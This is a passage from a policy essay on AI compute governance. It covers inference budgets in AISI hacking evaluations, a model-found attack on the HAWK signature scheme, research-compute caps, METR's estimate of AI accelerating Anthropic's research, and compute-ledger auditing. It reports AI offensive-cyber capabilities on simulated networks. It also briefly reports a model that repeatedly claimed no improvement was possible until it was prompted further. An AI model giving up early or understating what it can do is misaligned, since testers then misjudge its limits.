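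AISI also expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on narrow hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, a sevenfold increase from twenty times as many tokens. Models need millions of tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and billions for tasks that take a week, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first.

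AISI's longest published test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, with up to 100 million tokens, the model finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Its performance was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues found that a later version of the model completed a high share of the steps but levelled off before the limit. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results show what a model can do to a weakly protected company.

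A bigger budget doesn't make up for a much weaker model, at least on this test. The US standards agency NIST reports that with the same 100 million tokens, the leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, while the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 completed 17 and 11. Training still seems to determine much of what a model can do with a given amount of inference.

### The attack on HAWK

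These tests cost very little compared with what a determined user might spend. Even at 50 million tokens, an AISI attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on HAWK, at a cost of about $100,000 in usage. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

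Finding, developing and checking the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours. One Anthropic researcher worked with several copies of the model, mostly giving advice on project management. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. One copy rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another made it work. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK would need keys twice as long to restore its original security. Nobody was using HAWK yet, and its larger keys remain impractical to break.

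A second project, which also cost about $100,000, improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used encryption method. Claude produced a billion tokens of output. Its first attempts failed because it kept responding that no improvement was possible, and the researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something new. A tester who raised the budget without this prompting might have concluded that the model had reached its limit. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct, so cheap inference doesn't remove the need for skilled people when results are hard to check.

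The HAWK attack is good evidence that a large, well-directed budget can produce a result that experts missed. It is weaker evidence of how much the extra inference contributed, because Anthropic doesn't describe running the same search on a $1,000 budget. The attack also needed a very strong model.

### Where the gains flatten

Gains from extra inference are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying a stolen password. HealthBench tasks give no such signal, and all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. Telling them their scores after each answer added only half a point between the usual budget and the limit. Feedback helped much more on Humanity's Last Exam, where a larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

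Extra inference may favour attackers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared models on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and BOTS v1, a test of defensive security work. Success on Cybench rose with spending. On BOTS v1, spending more than $0.80 per question did not meaningfully improve results, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score while spending less than several weaker models. These are only two benchmarks, and other defensive work, such as finding flaws in one's own software, is more like the attack tasks.

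Some apparent limits come from the test itself. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) found that most of the gap between two sets of software for running the same agents disappeared when the tester allowed more time, because the slower one was taking longer to reach the same result. A curve that flattens below a perfect score is better evidence of a real limit, because a larger budget isn't helping with the remaining tasks, though better software might. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, more than nine in ten unsuccessful attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended before using up the budget, in most cases because the model kept submitting the same answer.

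Extra inference can also stop being worth the money while it still raises the success rate. AISI and Irregular measured the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. It is high at very small budgets because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as money goes into attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who can start again cheaply would stop near the budget where the cost per success is lowest, while one with a single valuable target might spend well beyond it.

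### Adding inference to the threshold

The simplest reform would add inference operations to a model's training total, but this would hardly affect the cases that worry people most. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation, $100,000 buys about 5×10²² operations, and probably fewer at Anthropic's usage prices. If a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, adding the whole search would raise its total by 0.05%.

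If a regulator added up all of a model's inference, the total would mostly reflect how much people used it. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day from a mediocre model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, the service would reach 10²⁶ operations in 500 days. A small team using a far stronger model for one attack would never get near that total.

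Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' weighted sum avoids the problem of scale because it counts multiples of inference instead of adding raw operations, but its inputs are hard to set. The right weight is much higher for FrontierMath than for HealthBench, and the developer doesn't know how much inference users will choose. Ord objects that compute thresholds identify dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the object. A regulator could count the largest budget that the developer's service allows for one task, but a user could ask for a summary at the limit and start a new session from it. McFadyen and colleagues' software kept long attempts going in roughly this way.

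Ord suggests keeping the main threshold at 10²⁶ operations and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long inference. A regulator could apply this before release, but reasoning models are now so common that it would nearly amount to a 10²⁴ threshold for everyone. Without a revenue or spending test, it would burden many small organisations, including the nonprofit behind Olmo 3, to catch a few models that become dangerous with enough inference.

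### Testing at high budgets

Regulators could leave the compute total unchanged and require developers to test each covered model at several inference budgets. AISI and McFadyen and colleagues both recommend reporting a curve of capability against compute instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is a lower bound on the model's capability. McFadyen and colleagues also want testers to report how many answers they allowed and whether the model received feedback on which were correct.

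Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 narrow hacking tasks, at the average of $10 per attempt, would cost about $3,600, which is modest for a frontier developer. Tests on the scale of the HAWK attack would cost far more. Twenty problems with five attempts each, at $100,000 per attempt, would cost $10 million, about 5% of the cost of pre-training a model with 10²⁶ operations at 30% utilisation. A company could afford that for its flagship model but probably not for every update. AISI is therefore trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs. This is risky when the curve of performance against budget bends, as it did for the later version of Mythos Preview.

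The regulator would still have to choose the highest budget to test. What attackers can afford today is too low, because the price per token keeps falling and a released model may stay in use for years. A better choice is what an attacker could afford towards the end of that period, although nobody knows future prices exactly. Larger budgets also make tests too easy sooner. AISI says that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, models succeed so often on its narrow hacking tasks that it can no longer calculate their time horizons.

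High-budget tests seem the best of the three options for addressing the danger of a single difficult attack, because they measure the ability directly and don't restrict users' spending. They do little about the danger of a large automated workforce, since a test of one copy doesn't show what a million copies would do.

### Duties on large-scale use

Rules on deployment address volume more directly. Regulators could require a company to assess risks before it runs a model on a very large scale, for customers or for its own research. They could also require it to identify customers who buy unusual amounts of inference. Ansari describes earlier proposals for cloud companies to check who is renting chips for AI development, as banks check their customers, and argues that the same companies could do this for inference. Checking inference customers would be harder, because a training run is one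 long job for a known customer, while inference consists of many small requests, many of them written by software.

A duty based on volume would also miss attacks like the one on HAWK. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 163,000 times the cost of that search. An account that spends $100,000 would hardly stand out, and an attacker could divide the work among several accounts. To find the attack, the company would have to look at what the customer was doing. This raises a serious privacy objection, because monitoring individual requests reveals far more about people than monitoring training runs does. A rule that used only billing totals would reveal less, but it couldn't distinguish a cyberattack from a company automating its bookkeeping.

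People can also avoid such duties by downloading a model and running it themselves. The best open-weight models were four to five months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's narrow hacking tasks in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months in 2025. Ord expected inference scaling to make open-weight models less dangerous, because each user would have to pay for the inference. Recent prices weaken that argument in the case of hacking. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Individual tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved reliably cost about $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

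A dollar limit on inference would loosen as prices fall, and it would already do little to restrict the cheapest models. A cap of $50 per task would stop the Opus run but allow 42 runs of the DeepSeek model. A token limit wouldn't depend on price, but it would count tokens from weak and strong models equally. In *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of electronic circuit layout, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. A limit of 20 million tokens per task would have restricted only the weaker model.

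## Whether research compute sets the pace of progress

A company can get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, but to get a better model it has to do research. That research needs people or AI agents to think of ideas and write code, and chips to test the ideas. If companies have more ideas than they can test, publishing how much compute they use for research would help outsiders forecast progress, and limiting that compute would slow progress. If good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, a limit would slow progress much less.

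### A formula for research

The formula at the centre of this debate comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who set it out in an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Software progress means algorithmic progress, as opposed to larger training runs. Labour includes the help that staff get from AI. Greenblatt measures that help as how much faster everyone would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to get as much done without it. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling compute alone raises it by 37%.

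Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company cut research from 66% to 20% of its chips. If its total compute and its labour stay the same, the formula gives

(20 ÷ 66)^0.45 = 0.58

so software progress slows by 42%. The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, and Greenblatt considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Slowdown from the cut |
|---|---|---|
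| 0.7 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 57% |

Greenblatt credits about two-thirds of AI progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, so if those runs kept growing on schedule, a 42% slowdown in software progress would slow AI progress as a whole by 28%. But the 66% in the example includes final training runs. If they take a tenth of development compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, they use 6.6 of the 66 units. A company that kept those runs at full size would have to cut compute for everything else from 59.4 units to 13.4. Software progress would then slow by 49%, and AI progress as a whole by about a third.

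The formula also holds labour fixed, which is increasingly unrealistic because AI agents do part of the research and run on chips that the limit covers. A company that had to switch off some of its agents would lose labour as well as experiments. If both inputs fell by 70%, the pace of progress would also fall by 70%, so the slowdown for a company that relies heavily on agents is probably between 42% and 70%.

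### If chips and researchers can't replace each other

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. At very high values, they are interchangeable. Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. The general version is

pace = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ elasticity

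Here L and C are labour and research compute as multiples of their present levels. The table shows the same cut, from 66% to 20%, at different elasticities, first with today's labour and then in a future where AI has made labour ten times as productive.

| Elasticity | Slowdown from the cut today | Slowdown from the cut with ten times the labour | Pace with ten times the labour and no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
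| 0 (fixed proportions) | 70% | 70% | 1.0 times today's |
| 0.5 | 51% | 67% | 2.0 times |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 42% | 42% | 3.5 times |
| 2 | 36% | 18% | 4.8 times |
| Infinite (interchangeable) | 31% | 5% | 6.0 times |

Today the choice of elasticity changes the result by roughly a factor of two, but it matters much more as AI labour grows. If compute and labour are hard to substitute for each other, a limit on research compute works better as AI improves, because companies have far more ideas than they can test. If they are easy to substitute, a limit that looked useful in 2026 could do very little once AI does most of the research.

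Estimates based on AI companies' spending disagree about how easily chips can substitute for researchers. Computing has become much cheaper relative to wages. If chips and researchers were poor substitutes, companies should have responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on people, and they haven't. This implies an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, or about 0.9 after allowing for better algorithms, which get more out of each chip. But an experiment near the size of the largest models has become more expensive, because those models have grown so fast. If researchers need experiments of that size, the same spending data give an elasticity of about zero.

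These estimates are weak evidence. They cover a handful of companies that pay their staff largely in shares and get some of their chips through investment deals, so neither wages nor chip prices are normal market prices. The companies also buy chips to earn revenue, not only for research.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the question either. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and having less compute makes experiments harder to run. Greenblatt's formula implies that a company with a tenth of the research compute and the same labour would progress about a third as fast. The followers have kept up better than that, but partly by learning from the leaders' models and published methods, so their progress doesn't show how far they could get with their own compute alone.

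### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. Over eleven weeks from mid-August to late October 2026, a small METR team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

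The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The team's main public evidence is the capability index that Kaplan also used. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

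Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case the 1.4 figure is too low. Unreleased models also affect the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate.

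METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration was due to AI (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*), and thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

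Outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redactions include the reasons for crediting AI and analyses of several possible bottlenecks. METR did say it had seen no significant bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration over the next year.

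Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend behind the doubling, but the 80% is a guess based on METR's judgement. That guess is worth taking seriously because METR had better access than anyone else outside the company, and Anthropic could redact material but not rewrite the conclusions.

### Whether added compute deserves some of the credit

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but training a model and testing ideas use compute differently. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once the extra research compute is counted.

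In Greenblatt's formula, the gain from one more chip depends on how much labour there is to use it. If AI makes researchers four times as productive, each chip becomes more valuable, and a company that can buy chips at a steady price should keep buying until it has four times as many for research. Progress then rises fourfold under the formula, and the exponents give labour 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% to AI and 36% to the compute that Anthropic added because of AI.

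Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the public accounts don't show much of it. Research compute could explain a large part of the acceleration only if it had grown much faster than its old trend, which already supported the old pace. Anthropic's total compute spending in the first nine months of 2026 was 4.3 times that of a year earlier, close to the fourfold yearly growth that You estimates since 2023. The share going to development rose from about 60% in 2025 to more than two-thirds in early 2026, which adds only about a tenth to development spending. Anthropic could also have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, but if final runs were already a small part of development, it had few to move.

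The assumption that compute prices will hold steady also looks doubtful. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill went on short-term capacity that cost more than its usual supply. If higher prices halved the number of doublings Tadepalli expects in research compute, AI's share would be 57% and compute's 23%.

None of this proves that METR's split is right. Dollar totals can hide changes in how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips, and nobody outside the company knows how much compute went to experiments in any month before or after October 2025. That lack of data is a good argument for publishing a separate research figure, even for people who oppose limits. Monthly totals would show whether research compute rose above its trend when progress sped up, which can't be determined from the shares Anthropic published for one week in July.

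In Greenblatt's formula, labour and compute multiply each other, so cutting research compute from 66% to 20% slows software progress by 42% whether AI caused nearly all of the recent acceleration or none of it. Tadepalli is right that the evidence favours limits on research compute if the exponent on compute is close to 0.45. But that exponent is an assumption, and the accounting doesn't test it.

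### How much AI speeds up researchers

A better test would compare how much researchers have sped up with how much progress in their models has sped up. If researchers have sped up a lot and progress hasn't, compute is probably limiting progress.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), in a personal analysis, calculates that the figure implies coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Greenblatt thought the true figure then was about 1.55 times. Cotra's (2026)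 *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* says that informal reports from Anthropic staff had reached about 12 times by the autumn.

The table converts each of these into a speed-up in overall AI progress, using Greenblatt's assumption that software accounts for two-thirds of that progress. The last column repeats the calculation with an elasticity of 0.5, where compute limits researchers more.

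| Labour speed-up | Source | AI progress, Greenblatt's formula | AI progress, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | Greenblatt's estimate for Mythos Preview | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's March poll | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | Informal staff reports, autumn 2026 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |

Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 is consistent with two explanations. AI may have made researchers about four times as productive, with compute mattering about as much as Greenblatt assumes. Or it may have made them 12 times as productive, as the staff say, with a shortage of compute for experiments wasting much of the gain.

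Cotra offers a third explanation, that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so a company needs more and more labour just to hold the faster pace. Assuming that labour and compute matter about equally, Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes 4 to 9 times the labour at first, and perhaps 10 times after some months. That is close to what the staff have reported, and it doesn't depend on an unusual shortage of chips.

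Surveys are a weak basis for choosing between these. People find it hard to imagine doing their current work without AI, and they use it for some tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a cleaner method, giving everyone the same job of speeding up a program that fine-tunes a model and randomly assigning each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot on a task with a clear score, and it compared two AI models, so it doesn't show the gain over working without AI. But repeating it with each new model could give firmer numbers than surveys.

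### What AI agents can and can't do without more chips

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic publishes this measure alongside its compute allocation because the two are more informative together. An agent that leads a project still needs chips to run on and additional chips to test its ideas.

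Some research work replaces compute directly by making code run faster. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gains on a company's production training code are probably much smaller, because experts have already worked on it a lot. Even so, they would let the company run more experiments on the same chips, which would weaken any limit set in chip-hours.

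Other work shows why small experiments aren't always enough. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

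Davidson's earlier point about methods that work much better at large scale applies here too. If such methods account for most software progress, researchers have to run large tests to find them, and even clever people with small budgets would miss them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of these methods. It also suggests that better data may account for most software progress. That makes the role of compute harder to guess, because AI agents can improve data by writing better filters and practice tasks, which mostly takes labour, or by generating enormous amounts of text, which mostly takes compute.

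Anthropic leans towards the view that compute sets the pace. It describes large-scale research progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results. It also lists the supply of chips and energy among the things that might stop the current trend, although it considers that unlikely.

### AI that improves its successors

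AI models that do research can help build better models, which then do more of the research. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it is the main reason people who worry about fast progress want to track research compute. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether the loop would speed up even if an AI company got no more chips, and divides it into three steps: more capable models provide more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models.

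Compute matters most at the second step. In Greenblatt's formula, with research compute fixed, doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by 2^0.55, an increase of 46%. Suppose each doubling of total research effort produces *r* doublings in the efficiency of AI software, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI labour that the same chips can supply. The loop then speeds up only if 0.55 × *r* is greater than 1, which requires *r* to be above about 1.8. If doubling efficiency also halves the compute each experiment needs, both inputs double together and *r* only has to be above 1. Nobody has measured *r* well enough to tell whether it exceeds either threshold.

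A limit on research compute wouldn't change either condition in Greenblatt's formula. It would slow the loop to 58% of its speed, so a year of progress would take about 21 months. If AI labour and compute are strong complements, a limit would have a much larger effect. At an elasticity of 0.5, software progress could never exceed 2.2 times today's pace, however much AI labour the company had, because it would run out of chips to test ideas on. Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% would lower that ceiling to two-thirds of today's pace.

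Davidson reads METR's result as evidence against the most extreme form of the bottleneck argument, in which extra labour hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. Progress at Anthropic doubled without a matching speed-up in training compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is close to that extreme form. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper checks this against two families of open-weight AI models and finds a consistent relationship between training compute and task length. This supports the link between an AI model's training compute and its ability, but it doesn't test whether research stalls without more chips.

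The evidence is much weaker against a moderate bottleneck, which would let research run several times as fast as today before compute limits it. An elasticity of 0.7, for example, would cap software progress at about 6.4 times today's pace, far above anything METR observed. Davidson finds such a bottleneck very plausible, and has only slightly raised the estimate of how much labour can achieve alone.

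Anthropic's safety policy already depends on this question, because it has a threshold for when AI is dramatically speeding up the company's research. The threshold is met when a year brings as much progress as two years would have before, and AI, rather than more staff or compute, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the change. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had considered it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by mid-July, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned against that view.

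Tadepalli's split would probably not change the answer, because 44% of the acceleration is still substantial. But a company could reach the same doubling with a larger share from compute, and outsiders could not tell without knowing how much compute its researchers used. The policy also needs that figure because a new model's benchmark scores show that research has sped up only months after the company finished that research, whereas the compute figure is available as soon as the company uses the compute.

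## Whether the uses can be told apart and audited

A figure for research compute is useful only if the company and an outside checker would put the same chip-hour in the same category. Much of a company's compute is easy to classify: answering a paying customer's chatbot query is serving, and a month-long pre-training run is development. Disputes arise over a few activities that fit more than one category, and laws and proposals differ in how they treat them.

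### Eight hard cases

The table compares four ways of counting. The minimum shares, 70% for serving and 25% for published safety research, are the AI Futures Project's example and leave 5% for everything else.

| Activity | Model's training total (EU, California) | Development spending (FRONTIER Act) | Dean and Larsen's cap | AI Futures Project's minimum shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Capped | Part of the 5% |
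| Synthetic data | Counts in the EU unless public, unclear in California | Probably counts | Capped | Part of the 5%, and no buying it from others |
| Customer conversations later used for training | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count | Capped | Counts as serving, but companies may not train on it |
| Internal coding agents | Doesn't count | Probably counts | Capped if they help build models | Part of the 5% |
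| Safety research that also improves capability | Counts only if it trains the released model | Counts | Capped | Counts as safety if published |
| Monitoring for misuse | Doesn't count | Unclear | Own category, not capped | Unclear |
| Idle chips | Doesn't count | Unclear | Own category, not capped | Unclear |
| Failed runs | Not in the EU, partly unclear in California | Counts | Capped | Part of the 5% |

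Most of the rules count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning as training or research. In practice these attempts are hard to identify from the outside, because the chips running them look like chips serving customers. An auditor therefore needs a record that links the attempts to the training job that used them.

A company might generate synthetic text in March for a model that it trains in September. It can calculate a training total once the model exists, but if it has to report every two weeks, it must classify the work in March. Dean and Larsen count all data generation and filtering as capabilities research immediately, whatever happens to the data later.

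Customer conversations can't be classified on the day they happen, because nobody knows then whether they will end up in a training set. If the company decides to train on them six months later, its old disclosures understate the compute that went into training. Counting these conversations also overstates the extra compute used to produce training data, since the company would have served the customer anyway. The AI Futures Project would avoid both problems by having companies agree not to train on customer data, though they would lose a good source of information about how their models fail in ordinary use.

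An internal coding agent might fix a billing page in the morning and rewrite training code in the afternoon. It uses compute for its own inference and for the experiments it starts, which often use more. Dean and Larsen's cap covers both when the work helps build models. IFP's approach would depend even more on identifying these agents because it targets only *automated* research, so an experiment might fall under the rule if an agent ran it but not if a person did.

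Safety research that also improves capability divides the proposals most. Dean and Larsen would cap it. Westover and Sheffield would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop either exemption if it made the definition too hard to apply. They want a definition that reasonable experts would largely agree on, even if they disagreed about how much a given project helps capability. The AI Futures Project would accept published work whatever its purpose. If a company kept the work private instead, auditors would estimate how much it would gain by building the findings into its best models. The same experiment could therefore be capped, exempt or part of a compulsory minimum.

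Monitoring is easier to separate, because a classifier that checks conversations for misuse runs as its own job. In Dean and Larsen's example, monitoring takes 4% of compute, about a fifth as much as serving. If a rule capped research compute and counted monitoring as research, any extra monitoring would leave the company less compute for experiments.

Counting idle chips in the total changes every share that regulators calculate. Idle chips include spares for replacing broken ones, machines under repair and new racks that nobody has switched on. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of chips are idle. A company in that position couldn't comply with the AI Futures Project's example shares, because the two minimums leave only 5%. A regulator would have to leave idle chips out of the total or set lower minimums.

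Failed runs complicate only a training threshold. In a company-wide ledger, the chip-hours spent on them count as research.

### From a log entry to a published share

In the first of the four steps in Dean and Larsen's method, the company logs every workload, with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran it. The entry for a research job also includes its code and datasets, links to any jobs or agents it started, and a link to the agent that started it, if there was one. An inference entry includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. A monitoring entry includes a link to the work being monitored. One of their sample entries is for a training job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it includes the name of the job's script and dataset.

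The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit, uses both AI models and people to classify each workload, and estimates how much compute was idle.

The ledger below covers two weeks at an invented company. I assume one hour on a newer chip equals 2.5 H100-hours, and I count one hour on Amazon's Trainium2 as two-thirds of an H100-hour, which is roughly Epoch AI's conversion.

| Workload | Logged as | Chip | Chip-hours | H100-hours | Classified as |
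|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Research | Newer chip | 100,000 | 250,000 | Capabilities |
| Attempts in reinforcement learning | Internal inference | Trainium2 | 150,000 | 100,000 | Capabilities |
| Agents rewriting training code | Internal inference | H100 | 60,000 | 60,000 | Capabilities |
| Training run that failed | Research | H100 | 40,000 | 40,000 | Capabilities |
| Safety project that makes agents more reliable | Research | H100 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Capabilities |
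| Safety project with no effect on capability | Research | H100 | 20,000 | 20,000 | Other internal work |
| Agents fixing the billing page | Internal inference | H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Other internal work |
| Customers, conversations kept for training | External inference | Trainium2 | 60,000 | 40,000 | Serving, trained on |
| Other customers | External inference | Newer chip | 120,000 | 300,000 | Serving |
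| Misuse classifiers | Monitoring | H100 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Monitoring |
| Chips not in use | Idle | Newer chip | 40,000 | 100,000 | Idle |

The total is 1 million H100-hours, so the company would publish these shares:

| Category | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 48% |
| Serving whose outputs feed back into training | 4% |
| Other serving | 30% |
| Monitoring | 5% |
| Other internal work | 3% |
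| Idle | 10% |

A cap on capabilities research would apply to the top two rows, which together make up 52% of the total. Without the conversion to H100-hours, their share would be 65%, because this company serves most of its customers on its fastest chips. The exact conversion rate matters much less, since counting the newer chip as 2 H100s instead of 2.5 only raises the share from 52% to 54%. Classification has a larger effect, because 16 of the 52 points come from reinforcement learning attempts and agents working on training code, which both appear in the log as inference.

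Third, the company would publish the shares along with its method, its conversion rates, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to appear. Assuming independent draws, a wrongly classified project that took 10% of the compute in that category would have a 96% chance of appearing in the sample, and one that took 1% would have a 26% chance. Publishing the sample would therefore let outsiders catch large mistakes but not most small ones.

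Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, then move it into financial filings or a new regulation with real penalties. They expect a legal duty would lead chief executives and boards to check the numbers themselves to avoid signing something false.

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides this job into confirming that the company's account matches the compute the auditors can see, and confirming that the company isn't using any they can't see. A company could misreport in either way, so even an accurate ledger is of little use if it is incomplete.

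Lifland argues that almost any plan to slow AI down requires auditing what companies run on their chips, even if the plan never mentions compute. Suppose a law makes a company wait 90 days before using a new model for research. An auditor would have to know what was running on all the company's internal chips to be sure that none was running the new model.

### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. The estimate assumes measures well beyond the basic log, and it must also assume that the auditors know roughly how much compute the company has, since checking the ledger would not reveal chips missing from it. The 6% figure is a forecast for a scheme they have only proposed, and they say in their newsletter version that they are "not very confident" in any given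 detail.

The figure matters more for tight limits than for loose ones. Suppose it means that research's true share of the company's compute could be six percentage points higher than reported. The table applies the earlier formula for months of delay to a company that cuts research from 66% of its compute while its total compute grows fourfold a year.

| Permitted research share | Possible true share | Extra research compute | Delay if the report is accurate | Delay if it is six points too low |
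|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 10 months | 8 months |
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 13 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 22 months | 16 months |

If the 6% is instead relative to the research figure, a reported 20% could be 21.2%, which would shorten the delay by only about two weeks.

The public would still learn most of what it wants to know from a reported research share of 66% if the true share were 60% or 72%. The same six-point error would be serious for small categories. Anthropic's safety work took perhaps 4% of its total compute in July, so an audit with that error couldn't show whether the company was doing any safety research at all.

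### Cloud records, evaluators and hardware

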